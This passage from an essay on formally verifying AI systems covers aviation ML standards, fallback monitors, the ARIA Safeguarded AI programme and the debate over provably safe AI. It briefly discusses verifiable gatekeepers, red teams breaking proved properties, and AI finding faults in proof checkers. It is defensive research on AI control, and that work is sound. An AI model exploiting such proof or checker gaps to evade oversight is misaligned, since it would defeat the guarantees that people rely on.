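Two standards bodies, EUROCAE in Europe and SAE International, have therefore been developing a separate standard for machine learning, known as ED-324 or ARP6983. Longuet and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the standard was still in development and included local robustness under the name "stability". The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published a concept paper in 2024 with guidance on machine learning that assists people or works with them.

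Applicants can also put ordinary software around a network. The function that limits the angle of a control surface would work just as well if a neural network supplied the commanded angle. A proof that the function enforces its limits would hold for any network, however large or badly trained. The proof would not show that the network's commanded angle was sensible within those limits, so a designer might add a monitor that hands control to a simpler program when something looks wrong.

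### Four predictions

**Companies will verify components before whole AI systems.** Proof size tends to grow with the square of the statement's size, and past successes were small or divided into parts. Likely early targets include the table of memory blocks in a serving system, the gateway for outputs and the access checks for agents.

Two people with AI agents verified the xv6 kernel in 102 days, which suggests that AI has broken the old trend in proof effort. This matters a great deal, but the size of what can be proved may grow much less than the effort falls. If the square law still holds and each line of proof takes a twentieth of the effort, the same total effort proves a statement only about 4.5 times as large. Donaldson also doubts that AI fundamentally changes the limits of automatic methods, because a language model cannot make a system's state space smaller. The prediction would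 be wrong if somebody proved an entire commercial serving system correct, including its scheduler and GPU code, before verified components of such systems came into wide use.

**Failures will move to specifications and assumptions.** Three of the five bugs that Intel's Core i7 proofs missed came from wrong specifications, CompCert's known bugs were in its unverified parts, and Balancer's attackers violated a property that nobody had stated. As more code comes with proofs, attackers will have more reason to look for these gaps.

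ARIA has set up a good test of this prediction. It is funding eight security projects with £22 million, according to its programme page, *Safeguarded AI*. The call for proposals describes eight-week cycles, with six weeks to build and verify, one for an independent team to attack the result, and one for review. The attackers can watch the whole development, so they will know what each proof assumes. The prediction is wrong if they repeatedly break proved properties while the stated assumptions hold. This could happen if AI systems become good at finding faults in proof checkers, which is why ARIA's call lists the checkers as a target for verification.

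AI may also help people write better specifications. *Learning-Infused Formal Reasoning* (Beg, O'Donoghue and Monahan, 2026) reports an experiment in which language models wrote formal annotations for C programs, with verification success rates of 83% to 95%. The annotations therefore usually matched the code, but they may not have matched what people wanted the code to do. For example, if a model read the angle function with 22 typed in place of 20, it could write the condition "leave inputs up to 22 unchanged", and the faulty code would pass.

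AI would help more by attacking a specification, such as by writing a useless or dangerous program that satisfies it. In *Safeguarded AI*, the revised thesis of ARIA's programme, Ammann calls for tools that show people hidden assumptions and counterexamples, because trust will increasingly rest on the specifications. Donaldson expects AI to leave fewer people with deep expertise and many more who know enough to be effective. If he is right, deep experts will be scarcest in the work that most needs judgement. A convincing refutation would be a set of projects in which AI helped write the specifications and wrong specifications became a rare cause of failure.

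**AI companies will adopt formal verification mainly in response to losses or outside requirements.** Intel acted after a costly bug and Météor's developers acted at a customer's demand, though Amazon's engineers promoted TLA+ on their own. If proofs become cheaper, more companies should follow Amazon's example. The prediction would fail if most large AI companies verified their serving software without a costly breach, a customer's demand or a legal requirement. The ARIA projects can't show whether it holds, because a public agency is paying for them.

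**Proofs about trained models will remain narrow.** They will mostly concern small networks with a few inputs, or small changes to chosen inputs. This is the least certain of the four predictions, because none of the past successes involved anything much like a neural network. Keeping a secret is easier to define than harmlessness, and a checked proof that a leading language model never reveals a particular secret, whatever the prompt, would refute the prediction.

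### The dispute over stronger guarantees

Some researchers expect much more than the industrial record suggests. "Provably safe systems" (2023), by Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, argues that people should build very capable AI systems that provably meet requirements set by humans, and that this is the only way to guarantee control. Tegmark and Omohundro expected this to become feasible soon, as AI began writing the proofs and methods for working out what happens inside a neural network improved.

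The xv6 proof supports the first point. If the second led to an ordinary program that did the same work as the network, engineers could verify that program with the methods that worked for other software. Nobody has extracted such a program from a large language model, and even then somebody would have to state the requirements. Only proof gives a guarantee, almost by definition, but every guarantee in the industrial record depended on assumptions, and some of those assumptions were false.

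"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" (2024), by David Dalrymple and colleagues, describes an approach that combines a mathematical model of how the AI system affects the world, a specification of acceptable effects, and a verifier that produces a proof that the system meets the specification, relative to the model. The guarantee can be quantitative, such as an upper limit on the probability of harm.

Railway engineers already model trains and track along with the software. Their experience suggests that this approach can succeed where people understand the surroundings well, as they do with a metro line. The coasting train and the 737 MAX illustrate the danger that a proof can succeed even when the specification leaves out speed or the model assumes that pilots always react promptly.

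Dalrymple led ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme when it began in 2024. It aimed to build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only through verifiable "gatekeepers". The programme has dropped that aim, moved £18 million from training AI models to general verification tools, and chosen cybersecurity as its first application. Ammann, who now directs it, says it changed course because AI progressed faster than expected and timely international agreement on gatekeepers became less likely. The programme is now concentrating on the kind of software where formal verification has worked before, but given Ammann's reasons, the change is not evidence that the proofs are impossible.

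Andrew Dickson argues the opposite in "Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety" (2024). He writes that physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of formal rules, and that nobody can collect accurate enough data about the state of the world to predict an AI system's effects. He concludes that people should be extremely sceptical of claims that proofs will soon give strong guarantees against the major threats from AI.

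Dickson's argument is weaker for software. ARIA restricts its claim to attacks that work by sending data to a program, which excludes deception of staff, wrong configuration, tampering with suppliers and physical side channels. It cites estimates that these "pure cyber" attacks account for 30% to 40% of the cost of all cyberattacks. Removing most of that cost would be valuable even if Dickson is right about everything else.

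Engineers can also prove something useful about a machine without complete physics. If a train's brakes always slow it by at least 0.8 metres per second every second, it can stop from 72 kilometres an hour within 250 metres. The proof needs only that lower limit on braking, which engineers can measure with a margin for wet rails. Dickson's objection is much stronger for a general-purpose assistant, because nobody knows a comparable limit on what people will do with its answers. The most direct way to refute him would be to find such a limit for one serious threat, prove that a system stays within it, and have the result survive determined attackers.
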